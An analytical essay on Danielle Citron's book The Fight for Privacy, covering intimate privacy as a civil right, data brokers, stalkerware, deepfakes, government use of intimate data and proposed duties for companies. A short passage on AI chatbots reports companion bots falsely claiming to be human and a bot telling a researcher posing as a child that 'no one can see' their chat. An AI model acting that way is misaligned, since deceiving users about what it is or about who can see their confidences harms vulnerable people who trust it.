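# Danielle Keats Citron's "The Fight for Privacy" and the case for intimate privacy as a civil right

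## What the book claims and how it was received

*The Fight for Privacy: Protecting Dignity, Identity, and Love in the Digital Age* is a 2022 book by Danielle Keats Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia. She argues that companies, individual abusers and governments expose people's intimate lives and mostly get away with it, and that American law should protect "intimate privacy" as a civil right.

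Citron has worked on privacy since 2005. She is vice president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a nonprofit she helped found in 2013 to fight nonconsensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images that someone takes, makes or shares without the consent of the person shown. Her first book, *Hate Crimes in Cyberspace* (2014), was about online harassment. In 2019 the MacArthur Foundation gave her one of its $625,000 "genius grants", and according to the news service of her school, UVA Law, she took a sabbatical to write a book for people who still did not see why intimate privacy matters. She interviewed 60 people for it. The book came out in October 2022, a few months after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Citron had submitted the text before a draft of that ruling leaked, but several reviewers read her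 warnings about reproductive data in light of the decision.

### What "intimate privacy" means

The book's shortest definition of intimate privacy is the extent to which others have access to, and information about, a person's body, mind, health, sex, sexual orientation, gender and close relationships. "Mind" includes thoughts, desires and fantasies, so the definition covers search histories and text messages. Aziz Huq (2024) quotes this definition in *On the Genealogy of Intimate Digital Harm*, the longest academic review of the book, and directs his main objection at it.

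Citron uses the term "intimate privacy" in two senses. In an interview with Julia Angwin of The Markup, she called it descriptive, because it names the privacy people want and expect, and normative, because it names the privacy they deserve in order to love, take part as citizens and work out who they are. The normative sense matters because if privacy were only what people expect, it would shrink every time they got used to a new intrusion, and a public resigned to apps selling its data would have no grounds for complaint. But a normative concept needs a reason for singling out intimate matters. Citron gave hers in CyberScoop's interview *In her new book, Danielle Keats Citron makes the case*, where she compared intimate privacy with the privacy of a bank account. She said financial privacy protects people from theft, but nobody would call it a condition of a dignified and fulfilled life.

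She traces the idea to 1890, when the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published "The Right to Privacy" in the *Harvard Law Review*. Alarmed by gossip newspapers and cheap portable cameras, they asked courts to recognise a new tort, a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue. Citron (2019), in *The Roots of Sexual Privacy*, retells their central example, in which a man writes to his son that he did not dine with his wife. Copyright is irrelevant because the letter has no market value, and so is defamation, because the news would hardly ruin him. Publishing the letter still wrongs him, because he was entitled to decide who would read it.

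Citron reads the 1890 article as an argument about sexual privacy. She points to its complaints about press reports of people's sexual relations, and to Warren's brother Ned, whose suspected homosexuality could have ruined the family socially. Her reading of the text is firmer than her inference about Ned as a motive, although Warren and Brandeis were defending domestic life in general and their own example concerns a dinner. This history gives Citron an American origin for a right that might otherwise look imported. In her account, the law then stalled. In 1960 the torts scholar William Prosser reduced the case law to four narrow privacy torts. Citron told Justin Hendrix (2022), in *Danielle Citron on The Fight for Privacy*, that these torts do not reach companies that amass and sell records of people's periods, partners and viewing habits.

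Citron developed the modern concept in stages. *Sexual Privacy*, her 2019 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, defined sexual privacy as the social norms that govern access to, and information about, people's intimate lives, and ranked it highest among privacy values. The article dealt with wrongs between individuals and left companies and governments for later. In 2021 she turned to companies in *A New Compact for Sexual Privacy*, which opens with apps that record menstrual cycles and sex toys that log how their owners use them. The 2022 book covers both individuals and companies, changes "sexual" to "intimate", and lists health, thoughts and close relationships in its definition.

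### From consumer protection to civil right

Citron's case starts from what people lose without intimate privacy, including the ability to form their own identity. In *The Roots of Sexual Privacy* she draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's comparison of social life to theatre to argue that people need a backstage where they can explore their bodies, sexuality and gender before anyone watches. Her example is the writer Janet Mock, a transgender woman who moved to New York and did not want every new colleague to know she was transgender, since they might then overlook everything else about her. Self-respect, the respect of others and love also depend on controlling who knows such things. Partners grow close by confiding in each other, which they do only when they trust each other to keep quiet. Citron also argues that a lack of privacy undermines equal opportunity. In *Sexual Privacy* she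 writes that women and people from marginalised groups suffer most of the abuse, lose jobs because of it and struggle to find new ones.

Citron says that American law disregards these losses and treats the collection and sale of intimate data as a consumer protection matter. Companies may collect and sell the data, as she told Hendrix, "so long as we don't lie about it", and a privacy policy at the foot of a web page is usually enough. This account is simplified, since Citron herself pointed out in 2019 that federal statutes restrict the disclosure of financial information, school records and driver's licence numbers. But no comparable statute covers an app's record of its user's sex life, which tends to support her argument.

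Citron argues that treating intimate privacy as a civil right would have practical and expressive effects. Nobody could violate it or trade it away without a good reason, and profit, efficiency and fun would not count. Anyone holding intimate data would become its guardian and owe duties to the people it describes. Citron also sees law as a teacher, and thinks a civil right would show victims that they matter, stop police officers from telling them to switch off the computer, and end software engineers' habit of building first and dealing with harm later.

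Citron uses "civil right" in a wider sense than is usual in America. Modern civil rights statutes mainly forbid discrimination against members of protected groups. Citron combines this meaning with an older one, an entitlement that everyone holds. Her phrase, quoted by Sue Halpern in the *New York Review of Books*, is "both a basic entitlement and an antidiscrimination mandate". So a straight white man whose ex-girlfriend posts his nude photographs has the same right as anyone else, and the law would add special protection for people whom abusers target for their sex, race or sexuality.

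Sympathetic readers disagree about what this amounts to. At a UVA Law book event, recorded as *Citron panel*, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove contrasted Citron's civil right with the European Union's fundamental right to privacy. He said the European right protects dignity for its own sake, while Citron's protects privacy because equality depends on it. That approach, he said, suits a country that has a working body of civil rights law but a constitution that never mentions privacy. In her own interviews, Citron puts more weight than Solove does on the right being universal. Huq found that the book uses "fundamental right" and "civil right" interchangeably. The distinction matters when drafting a statute, because a discrimination claim normally requires proof of bias and a universal entitlement does not.

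Huq notes that the book offers no evidence on whether a new legal label changes how people behave, and the research he collects is mixed. Maggie Wittlin found in 2011 that seatbelt laws raised seatbelt use whatever the level of enforcement. Kristen Underhill found in 2020 that many people misunderstand how far anti-discrimination rules protect them in health care, and people can learn little from a right they misunderstand. Citron, Penney and Shore Ingber (2025), in *The Expressive Power of Protecting Intimate Privacy*, grant that scepticism was warranted while proof was missing, and then report that legal and platform protections both have a positive effect on people's intimate expression. This finding concerns the law's effect on potential victims and leaves open whether it would also influence abusers, police officers or engineers.

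### One right for the hidden camera and the tracker

Secretly filming someone and tracking visits to an adult site are not obviously the same wrong. A man who hides a camera in a hotel bathroom wants to see a particular woman undressed, and when she finds out, she knows exactly what he did to her. An advertising tracker logs that a device visited the site, but quite possibly no one ever looks at the record, and the visitor may have clicked "agree".

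Citron treats them together for two reasons. First, apps and websites pass intimate data to advertisers and data brokers (companies that gather and sell information about people they have no direct dealings with), and brokers sell dossiers to law enforcement, so data collected for marketing can become evidence. She told Angwin that individual invaders and corporate spies alike are "handmaidens to governments". Second, lawmakers who address one technique at a time always fall behind. They ban posting nude photographs without consent, then find that the statute doesn't cover pictures taken up a skirt. After they fix that, deepfakes appear (images or videos altered by software so that a real person seems to do something they never did). Citron told CyberScoop that, with the right concept, the law could address each new method as it appeared.

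Solove also praised this connection because courts have long dismissed privacy harms as abstract, and Citron's stories tie them to bodies, health and sex, where they are hard to call trivial. I think this is true, but he did not mention the risk that readers horrified by the bathroom camera may accept claims about trackers that need their own evidence.

Huq, who teaches law at the University of Chicago, shares Citron's aims but rejects her concept of intimate privacy. The book presents its "constellation" of abuses as "a single problem", and Huq argues that three kinds of case fall outside its own definition. The first is deepfake pornography, which often combines a public photograph of the victim's face with somebody else's body and so discloses nothing intimate about her. Huq would class it with defamation because it is a damaging falsehood about her. He adds that a dead person shown in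 a deepfake has, on Citron's account, no intimate privacy left to lose but still has a reputation.

His second case is the harassment that can follow exposure. News that a deepfake of the video streamer known as QTCinderella existed was enough to bring her a flood of harassment, although by Huq's account its maker had deleted it before it spread. A theory centred on access to intimate information does little to account for this harassment. His third case is cyberflashing, the sending of unrequested genital pictures. In a 2017 survey he cites, 41 percent of women aged 18 to 36 had experienced it. The sender exposes himself and learns nothing about the woman who receives the picture.

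The deepfake objection is the weakest of the three. "False light", one of Prosser's four privacy torts, already covers publicity that gives a false picture of someone, so American lawyers have treated fabrications as a privacy matter for decades. The cyberflashing objection is harder to answer. Kirkus Reviews, in its 2022 review *The Fight for Privacy*, lists cyberflashing among the violations the book surveys, and Rhoda Feng, reviewing the book for Washington Monthly, reports that Citron wants to make it a felony. Citron evidently counts it as part of the problem, but the definition does not cover it.

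Still, all three cases concern abuse by individuals. They show that the definition is too narrow for what Citron wants to do with images, but they do little to distinguish the camera from the tracker. On that question, Huq's complaint is almost the opposite. He thinks the book treats both as misdeeds by identifiable wrongdoers, when an online economy that sells attention and personal data rewards collecting and circulating intimate material. He would start instead from how digital practices keep subordinate groups subordinate. That approach would easily cover cyberflashing and the harassing crowd, but it fits less well with Citron's universal entitlement, which must also protect people outside those groups.

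I think the most defensible reading is that intimate privacy is one reason for several different laws. Citron's own proposals already work that way. She asks for limits on what companies may collect and sell, and separately for lawsuits and takedown orders against abusers and the sites that host them. The second set would include changes to Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from most liability for what users post. A legislator could accept the common reason and still write quite different rules for cameras and trackers, though the shared reason doesn't determine how much harm each one causes.

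Later scholarship raises a different worry, about sexual expression. Brenda Dvoskin (2024), in *Speaking Back to Sexual Privacy Invasions*, argues that part of the injury comes from how society interprets exposure. A teacher loses her job over a leaked nude photograph because other people decide that it disgraces her, so platforms that ban nudity in the name of sexual privacy may suppress speech that could change their minds. Dvoskin and Kadri (2025), in *Safe Sex in the Age of Big Tech Feminism*, extend the argument to a movement of lawmakers, companies and advocates, whose approach they call "prudish, personal, punitive, and profitable", though they acknowledge that Citron has criticised some of the measures they oppose. Citron had responded to an early form of this objection in *Sexual Privacy*, where she wrote that punishing a man who posts a woman's nude photographs affirms that the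 choice of viewer was hers and implies no shame about her body. Her response answers the charge against her principle, but it does not help much with platforms that find it cheaper to remove all nudity than to ask who consented.

### The reviews

Citron's own page for the book combines press extracts with praise from the computer scientist Hany Farid, the law school dean Erwin Chemerinsky and the author Safiya Noble. Such endorsements are advertising, but the independent reviews were also favourable, if less uniformly. Kirkus gave the book a star and called it an "informed, bracing call to action" with plausible reforms. Publishers Weekly's *The Fight for Privacy* (2022) called it "a cogent argument for reform". In India, Ambika Vishwanath wrote sympathetically about it in *Privacy cannot be Bartered*. The *Global Privacy Law Review* also reviewed it.

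Jessica Lake, in Australian Book Review's *Privacy and power* (2022), found the case for a civil right convincing and the definition "both encompassing and precise", close to the opposite of Huq's finding. Feng called the book authoritative and agreed that existing legal tools are weak, but judged parts of the argument "underdeveloped" and doubted that data brokers would ever become guardians. The Stanford Social Innovation Review's reviewer found the book "remarkably effective" as a call to action but "almost dogmatic" about protecting data. The "dogmatic" remark referred to Citron's answer on people who could not afford an app if it charged a fee instead of selling their data. She suggests that government or charities might help, and where they cannot, she would accept losing the service.

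Halpern called a civil right to intimate privacy Citron's most radical idea. Huq described the book as "serious, even necessary" but complained that its reforms were not radical enough. He expected lawsuits to help mainly the victims who could afford a lawyer, and to leave companies' business model unchanged.

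## How companies, abusers and governments expose intimate life

In *A New Compact for Sexual Privacy*, Citron sorts the companies that hold intimate data by whether people deal with them directly. The first group consists of period and dating apps, adult sites, and the makers of devices such as smart speakers. The second includes advertisers, analytics firms, data brokers, sellers of stalking apps, and sites that host nonconsensual images. A woman who dislikes what her period app collects can delete the app, but she has no such choice about a data broker, whose name she probably doesn't know.

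### From the app to the broker

Users typed in most of the intimate information that companies hold about them. In Glow's Eve app, women logged whether they reached orgasm during sex, and "Faked It" was one of the possible answers. When the journalist Judith Duportail used European data protection law to request her records from Tinder, the company sent her 800 pages. Some devices collect information without any typing. When researchers at Northeastern University played audiobooks and episodes of *Gilmore Girls* to smart speakers, the devices wrongly made 63 recordings in 21 hours.

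The data then passes to the second group, often through tracking code that an app or site owner lets another company install. Flo, a period app, sent Facebook information about when its users had their periods and were trying to conceive. Two other period apps, Maya and MIA Fem, also sent Facebook details of contraception and sexual encounters, even for women who had no Facebook account. Grindr, a gay dating app, gave its users' HIV status to two companies it had hired to improve the app. After BuzzFeed News reported this in 2018, Grindr announced that it would stop.

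Citron's evidence on adult sites comes from Elena Maris, Timothy Libert and Jennifer Henrichsen, who examined 22,484 of them. They found that 93 percent let outside companies collect information about visits, with an average of seven companies per site. Google's trackers were on 74 percent. A page's address can reveal as much as its contents, since 45 percent of addresses contained words pointing to a particular sexual interest. Only 11 percent of the sites' privacy policies mentioned possible data collection by third parties. The researchers measured who could observe the visits but not what the observers did with the information. Google denied building advertising profiles from it.

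Brokers combine such records with public ones. By 2020 about 4,000 brokers held information on 98 percent of Americans, according to Barland, who summarised the book for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. Some sell lists of people who may have been raped, contracted HIV or searched for abortion services. A broker can put someone on such a list by mistake, and she is unlikely to find out.

The book's best evidence of how data travels from an app to public exposure is the case of Jeffrey Burrill, a priest who was secretary general of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops. In July 2021 The Pillar, a Catholic news site, reported that he used Grindr regularly and had visited gay bars on work trips. By Barland's account, Grindr sold his data to advertising networks, which sold it to a broker, which sold it to The Pillar, all legally. The case shows that a small newsroom without any power to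 demand records could trace advertising data to a named person, though one exposure of a prominent man can't show that this happens often.

The evidence on employers and insurers is more limited. The video game company Activision Blizzard paid employees a dollar a day to let it see data from a pregnancy app made by Ovia Health, which passed the data to the personnel department with names removed. Citron warns that such data could raise health insurance costs or hold back a woman's pay. She also cites the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which warns that insurers might use data brokers' scores to classify people as higher risk. She documents the employer's access to the data but gives no case of a woman losing a promotion because of it.

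Citron has clearer evidence of harm from cases where hackers stole the data. In 2015 hackers published the names and sexual preferences of millions of members of Ashley Madison, a site for people seeking affairs. One member, a Baptist minister named John Gibson, killed himself days later and left a note describing his shame. Criminals were still using the records for extortion years later.

### What AI systems infer and what people tell them

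Companies may be able to infer intimate facts that nobody has disclosed to them. The law professors Paul Ohm and Scott Peppet call this "everything reveals everything", and Citron adopts the phrase. A company trains a system on data about people whose intimate facts it already knows. The system finds patterns in their shopping, movements or browsing that correlate with those facts, and the company then looks for the same patterns in people who have told it nothing. In 2021 Citron wrote that companies might soon do this very accurately. A wrong guess can also do damage if an insurer acts on it.

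If a shopping list can reveal a pregnancy, Citron's scheme has a problem, because no clear line separates intimate data from other data, and a law that covers only intimate data covers too little. She accepts this and calls for strong basic rules for all personal data, with stricter ones for intimate data.

Citron also worries that vendors will use intimate data to train systems that score people for jobs, housing and insurance. Her main example of a biased system is a hiring tool that Amazon tested. The tool learned from the company's past practice and marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" or came from graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon abandoned it, and the public found out from a Reuters report. The tool worked from résumés, so the case shows bias but not misuse of intimate data. A complaint against Airbnb by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy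 group, is closer to her concern. It quoted a patent for software that would look for "negative traits" in prospective guests, including involvement in sex work, but the patent alone doesn't show that Airbnb uses such software.

Citron replies that better evidence is out of reach because vendors keep their systems secret and rejected applicants never learn why they were rejected. Staff in state attorneys general's offices told her that their hardest problem was working out which of countless vendors to investigate. These obstacles are a good reason to make companies disclose how they score people, but they do not prove that scoring on intimate data is common.

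Washington Monthly reports that Citron is also concerned that intimate data "has been or can be" used to send self-harm videos to people whose anxiety and depression are getting worse. That wording combines a claim about what has happened with one about what could happen, and the two need different proof. A recommendation feed can send such videos without anyone at the company knowing that a user is ill, because it ranks videos by what holds her attention. Citron does have a documented case of deliberate manipulation in FEMM, a period app run by an anti-abortion group. The app gave users material that called birth control unsafe and did not tell them who was behind it.

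The book came out about two months before ChatGPT, and people now describe to chatbots in full sentences problems they once typed as a few search terms. In evidence to the US Senate, the Cordell Institute (2023), whose members include two scholars Citron draws on, Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards, called large language models "hungry for data", "leaky" and "sneaky". Later measurements support the charge of leakiness. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web and mobile versions of nine prominent AI chat services. Several sent outside companies conversation titles, users' prompts or screenshots, often with a persistent identifier that could tie them to a user. Some also left links to conversations open to anyone, so a tracker that received a link could read the whole exchange. As with the adult sites, the evidence shows what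 data leaves the service, but not what the recipients do with it.

Companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or lover, encourage users to confide even more. In November 2026 the law academic Andelka Phillips asked several companion bots whether they were human, and reported their answers in *The Ticker Tape*. Two on Character.AI said they were, including one playing Oscar Wilde, while a bot on a rival service, Nastia, said it was "not quite human". A few screenshots cannot show how often bots claim to be human, and presumably few people believed the one playing Oscar Wilde.

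The records can also outlast the company that collected them. According to the blogger Markus Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a bidder in Character.AI's bankruptcy would pay $10 million for the app and its users' chats, on condition that the records transfer without anyone asking the users again. A public filing contains a chat in which one of the company's bots told a researcher posing as a 12-year-old that "no one can see ...". If the sale goes through, another company will hold what users confided to Character.AI, which blurs Citron's division between companies people deal with and companies they do not.

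### The tools of individual abusers

Abusers often buy their tools from companies. Stalking apps, also called stalkerware, let a jealous partner monitor a phone's calls, texts, searches and movements in real time, and can turn the phone into a microphone that picks up conversation within fifteen feet. The sellers advertise that the phone's owner will not notice. One developer renamed its "GirlFriend Call Tracker" the "Family Locator" without changing the service. Even when a victim finds the software, Barland notes, the police often don't know how to remove it. Because the apps are built to stay hidden, any count of victims is likely too low.

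South Korea is Citron's main example of hidden cameras. She told Hendrix that women there used to take kits into public toilets to plug holes in the walls, and wore masks in case a camera was streaming them to a website. She also said there were really no public toilets without hidden cameras, which must be an impression, not a count. But the fear was widespread enough that, as Angwin records, women took to the streets in 2018 to protest that offenders faced no consequences.

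In sextortion, an abuser threatens to publish intimate images unless the victim pays or sends more, as happened to "Joan", a young lawyer who was filmed in a hotel bathroom. Citron's examples are mostly women, but Huq's *On the Genealogy of Intimate Digital Harm* cites a 2022 statement by Australia's eSafety Commissioner that young men are the most affected by sexual extortion. In UVA Law's *Citron Franks Convo*, a conversation with her colleague Mary Anne Franks, Citron said many people who share nude photographs without seeking money or revenge want to impress their friends and pass the pictures around like trading cards.

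Anyone with a photograph online can become a victim of fabricated intimate images. An app released in 2019 turned a picture of a clothed woman into a realistic nude for a flat fee, so an abuser no longer needed a stolen photograph, a hidden camera or any skill.

The book's best-known deepfake victim is Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist. After she criticised Prime Minister Narendra Modi, someone put her face into a pornographic clip that spread to a vast number of Indian phones. Her address and phone number also became public. Strangers sent her rape and death threats and asked what she charged for sex. She stopped writing, according to Washington Monthly. Citron treats the case as an abuse by government. The timing makes a political motive likely but does not prove that officials made the clip. The effect on Ayyub's work is much better established, and it supports Citron's claim that sexual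 humiliation can silence a critic even when the images are false.

### What the interviews and numbers can show

Citron's 60 interviewees came from the United States, Britain, Australia, Israel, India and Iceland. Most were women, many belonged to sexual or gender minorities, and the men were often gay. The interviewees described lasting damage. Two years after her ex-husband posted intimate pictures of her on fake accounts and sent them to the school where she taught, "Anna" still could not bring herself to date. Annie Seifullah, a New York high school principal, saw her former partner's stolen photographs of her in the *New York Post*, and the education authorities then blamed her for the publicity.

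Citron does not claim to be neutral. She told Franks that she felt like the guardian of her interviewees' experiences, and she showed them drafts to make sure they were comfortable with the text. This was considerate and probably helped them to speak, although an investigator testing a disputed account would not work this way. The interviews are good evidence of what exposure does to a person, but they don't show how many people it happens to, since Citron sought out those who had suffered. They also provide little evidence about trackers. Huq observes that the overwhelming majority of the book's evidence concerns specific bad acts by a person or company, while its discussion of routine overcollection is brief.

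To show how often sexual images are shared without consent, Citron relies on a 2017 survey by her own group, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative. One in eight of the social media users surveyed said someone had shared sexual images of them without consent or threatened to. Ruvalcaba and Eaton (2019) published the journal version. They recruited 3,044 adults through Facebook advertisements, with quotas to match the number of men and women in each state, and found that one in 12 had had such images shared. Rates were higher among women and sexual minorities. Most cases dated from the victim's late teens or early twenties, and the victim typically knew the person responsible, according to FIU News' *Nonconsensual porn is a growing threat among young adults* (2019).

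An earlier survey, Data & Society's *Nonconsensual Image Sharing*, found that one in 25 online Americans had faced either a threat to post an image or an actual posting. Only 2 percent reported an actual posting, about a quarter of Ruvalcaba and Eaton's rate. The gap is partly due to definitions. Ruvalcaba and Eaton counted sharing by any method and for any reason, including a boyfriend showing a photograph to his friends, whereas Data & Society asked about pictures posted online.

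The recruiting differed as well. Quotas can balance a sample by sex and state, but they can't correct for people who answer an advertisement because the subject has affected them. Vice's *One in 25 Americans Say They've Been a Victim of Revenge Porn* reported that Data & Society's researchers interviewed more than 3,000 people aged 15 and over by phone. Some victims won't admit their experience to a stranger. Recruiting by advertisement may therefore overstate the problem, and phone interviews may understate it. Neither method can count people who don't know that their images are circulating, but even the lower figure would mean millions of Americans.

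Other figures also need careful reading. Huq cites a 2018 survey in which over half of British teenagers knew someone who had circulated a peer's intimate images, but many of them could have known about the same incident. An Australian agency and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative each saw cases rise by more than 200 percent during the pandemic, which could reflect more abuse, more reporting or both.

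The book's figure of 9,500 websites devoted to intimate image abuse dates from 2022. In her 2021 article, Citron wrote that more than 3,000 porn sites featured "revenge porn" as a genre. The number did not necessarily triple in a year, because the earlier figure was not limited to sites devoted to such abuse.

Estimates of the number of deepfakes also rose quickly. In 2019 the detection company Deeptrace counted nearly 15,000 videos online, of which 96 percent were sexual, and almost all of those showed women. The book gives 50,000 for 2020, about 95 percent of them sexual, and in 2022 Citron told CyberScoop that there were over 60,000. Roughly nine-tenths of the videos in Deeptrace's count, 13,254 in all, were on nine sites that specialise in deepfake pornography, so the sexual share depends partly on where the researchers looked. They would have missed a fake that pupils shared in a private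 chat, and counts of videos leave out the still images that "undressing" software makes. These figures also predate the spread of cheap image and video generators, so today's number is probably far higher.

### Governments as exposers and buyers

Citron's main American example of exposure by a government concerns Peter Strzok, an FBI counterintelligence official, and Lisa Page, an FBI lawyer. Both had worked on the investigations into Hillary Clinton's emails and the Trump campaign's ties to Russia. One evening the Justice Department invited reporters to read, but not copy or take away, 375 text messages between the two. Strzok and Page had disparaged Donald Trump in the messages, which also revealed that they had had an affair. The story was widely reported by the next day, and Trump repeatedly attacked them on Twitter as traitors. Page resigned and the FBI fired Strzok. Both sued under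 the Privacy Act, a 1974 law that restricts what federal agencies may disclose from their files on individuals.

Citron told Hendrix that she was their unpaid expert on harm in those lawsuits, so her account comes from one side of a legal dispute. The case is also less clear than she makes it. The political opinions of two people investigating a presidential candidate are a matter of public interest, even though FBI policy allowed them to hold and express such opinions. The affair is much less a matter of public interest, and her complaint is strongest there.

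Since the *Dobbs* ruling, Citron's larger concern has been data that governments buy. She told UVA Law that period-app records bought from brokers, together with location data, could become circumstantial evidence of an illegal abortion, but she did not cite a prosecution. Period records alone would be poor evidence, since a gap in an app's calendar could also mean a late period, a miscarriage or a user who forgot to log.

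Location data looks more dangerous. If The Pillar could connect a priest's phone with the bars he visited, the police could presumably connect a woman's phone with a clinic in another state. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police need a warrant to get location records from a phone company. But they may be able to buy similar data from a broker without one. Citron told CyberScoop that the police should not buy it.

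## Setting duties for companies that hold intimate data

Stopping the police from buying intimate data would leave it with brokers, who could sell it to someone else. Citron's programme for companies starts with whether they should have the data at all. In UVA Law's *Citron Foundation talk*, which she gave before the book came out, she based her idea of companies as "data guardians" on civil rights law, which makes universities responsible for fair access to education, employers for fair treatment at work, and transport companies for accommodating disabled passengers. She calls these institutions guardians of the opportunities they control.

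Citron set out the duties in most detail in her 2021 article *A New Compact for Sexual Privacy*. By the time she gave interviews about the book, she had made some of them stricter.

### What a company may collect

Citron would ban any service that exists to collect intimate data without consent. The ban would cover stalking apps, software that "undresses" women in photographs, and sites that host nonconsensual images, though banning the sites would also require changing Section 230. As precedents she cites the Privacy Act, which stops federal agencies from collecting information solely about people's First Amendment activities, and *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the civil rights group to hand over its membership list. Both restrict governments, so they only weakly support a ban on private services.

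A federal wiretapping statute comes closer, making it a crime to make, sell or advertise a device whose design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. In 2014 the head of StealthGenie, a spyware company, pleaded guilty under it and had to pay $500,000, but when Citron wrote in 2021 she knew of no later federal case against a spyware seller. Sellers are difficult to prosecute partly because of the word "primarily", since they can answer that parents also use the app to find their children. They could raise the same defence under Citron's own test, which depends on what a service exists to do.

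In 2021 Citron proposed that other companies could collect intimate data only when strictly necessary for medical research or "a legitimate business purpose", which she said included advertising. This test was rather easy to pass, since a company that sells targeted advertising can always say it needs to track people. Advertising no longer qualifies under the test she described to Angwin in 2022, which lets a guardian collect only what it strictly needs to provide its product or service, with a separate allowance for legitimate government processes.

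A company with a good reason to collect intimate data would still need meaningful consent. Citron's standard combines the "knowing and voluntary" test for giving up a constitutional right with the informed consent that doctors must obtain. She takes it largely from the privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog. The company would have to explain what it wants to collect, how it will use the data and how long it will keep it, and describe vividly what could happen if the data leaked. It should ask rarely, because people who face one pop-up after another agree just to make them stop. Refusing must be as easy as agreeing, and a company that can provide its service without the data may not turn away people who refuse.

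Citron applies the standard to three kinds of company. One is an adult site, which can show videos without recording who watched them, so visitors must be able to refuse the recording and keep browsing. Under the 2021 rules, the site could ask to record their viewing for advertising if it disclosed that purpose and offered money or extra features in return. The 2022 rules barred it from collecting the data for advertising even with permission.

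A dating app needs some intimate data, because it can't match people without knowing whom they want to meet. It may therefore make consent a condition of joining, provided it uses the data only to run the service. This part of the scheme is the same in both years.

Data brokers provide no service to the people in their files. In 2021 Citron proposed requiring brokers to contact these people, explain the business interest in their data, offer something in return and accept a refusal without consequences. She wrote that the industry would survive and lose only the presumption that it may take data without asking. Her 2022 version forbids selling intimate data at all, and it is hard to see how brokers that deal in such data could survive under it.

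Citron considered a looser rule that would let companies collect intimate data whenever they had a reasonable basis and people would expect it. She rejected this rule because it would do too little to slow collection. Advertisers might well meet its requirements, since most people now expect websites to track them.

Citron's work on nude images shaped this view. At a meeting with technology companies in 2015, Mary Anne Franks suggested that sites require written consent from the person in a nude photograph before anyone could post it. A company safety official objected that fewer photographs would then appear, because the people in them would refuse. Citron and Franks saw this as a reason to require consent. The story also suggests that a strict consent rule might nearly ban some kinds of collection. Citron would probably accept that result, but her opponents are right to count it as a drawback.

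### What it owes people afterwards

A company would need fresh consent to use data it already holds for any new purpose. If a user let a period app use their records to predict their next period, the app could not pass those records to an insurer without asking again. Medical researchers know that finding people again to ask for consent is expensive, and Citron welcomes the expense because companies would ask only when the new use was worth it. Companies would also have to delete the data as soon as the original purpose ended, as American law already requires for video rental records.

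The ban on sale is the strictest of her rules. Citron told Hendrix that people may sell their own intimate data to a company they deal with, but that the company may never resell it, even with their consent. This is in tension with her 2021 article, which defended consent because it lets people decide for themselves. The best argument for treating resale differently is that users can judge the app they are using to some extent, but can't judge the unknown companies that might buy their data from it.

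Citron also proposes a "Do Not Sell My Intimate Data" registry, according to Washington Monthly. Nobody would need it if all such sales were illegal, so the registry makes most sense as a fallback where lawmakers will not pass a ban. California has a similar system for personal data in general. Since January 1, 2026, residents have been able to use a state website called DROP to send one deletion request to every eligible registered broker. Parab and Katre (2026) report that more than 155,000 people had signed up by January 20. That is a quick start but still under half a percent of the state's population, and a ban would also protect people who never hear of the website.

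Citron adds duties of loyalty, care, confidentiality and non-discrimination. Loyalty means acting in the interests of the people whose data a company holds, so a dating app could not use what it knows about a lonely subscriber to push him into spending more. Richards and Hartzog, who developed the idea in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), acknowledge doubts about what loyalty would require, including whether a company must do what its users ask or what is best for them when the two conflict.

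Citron models her non-discrimination duty on the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which forbids employers to use genetic information in employment decisions. WIRED's *The US Needs to Recognize Intimate Privacy as a Civil Right*, an excerpt from the book, presents the act as an example of limiting a data practice because the practice threatens a protected group's opportunities. Citron also wants companies to be open about automated decisions on jobs, housing, credit and insurance, because a non-discrimination rule would be hard to enforce if scoring were secret.

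### Orders to stop

In addition to the fines and damages that lawmakers usually argue about, Citron proposes court orders that stop repeat offenders from processing intimate data. A court would first order a company to meet its legal duties. If there is clear evidence that the company has disobeyed, the court would bar it from processing intimate data until an independent audit shows that it complies. If it fails again, the court would make the bar permanent, which Citron, borrowing a phrase from Hartzog, calls the "data death penalty". She wants the orders to be mandatory because judges are reluctant to issue injunctions when a statute leaves them the choice.

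Citron takes her precedents from Europe. After a breach at the Irish company Loyaltybuild exposed the data of 1.5 million people, the national regulator told it to stop processing personal data for three months. Loyaltybuild took seven months to fix the problems and lost millions of euros. In 2019 Hamburg's regulator began proceedings to stop Google's staff and contractors from listening to recordings from its home speakers, and Google promised to stop transcribing them. By contrast, Norway fined Grindr for sharing users' data with advertisers. Citron described such enforcement as whack-a-mole in *The Assault on Privacy*, a sponsored interview in The Chronicle of Higher Education.

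She admits that even a month's halt could destroy some companies, and that new ones would suffer more than established ones. Two colleagues at Boston University asked her whether a dishonest company might simply close and start again. Citron answered that a bad reputation would put off investors. But that would hardly trouble the seller of a stalking app, who needs little money to start. An order is harder to escape if it binds the person as well as the company, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did in 2021 when it banned both SpyFone, a stalking-app company, and its chief executive from the surveillance business.

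### Who would pay, and who would comply

Many apps are free because they earn money from users' data. If they lost that income, Citron expects some to charge a subscription, and others to keep a basic version free and charge for extras. She hopes charities would help too. Reproductive justice groups, for example, could pay for period apps, and LGBTQ organisations could hire people to build dating apps. She also cites the law professor Ryan Calo, who argues that people will pay more readily for a service they trust. She gives no figures for any of this. An app funded by a cause may also have its own reasons for misleading users, as with FEMM, the period app run by an anti-abortion group.

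In the WIRED excerpt, Citron puts the burden on companies to prove their claim that collecting intimate data brings people useful products and new discoveries. She thinks they have offered little evidence for it. This is a fair challenge, though she doesn't estimate how many people would lose a service they value. The loss may be smaller than the industry suggests, because her rules restrict tracking, not advertising itself. An adult site that keeps no record of its visitors could still sell ad space to a company that wants to reach them.

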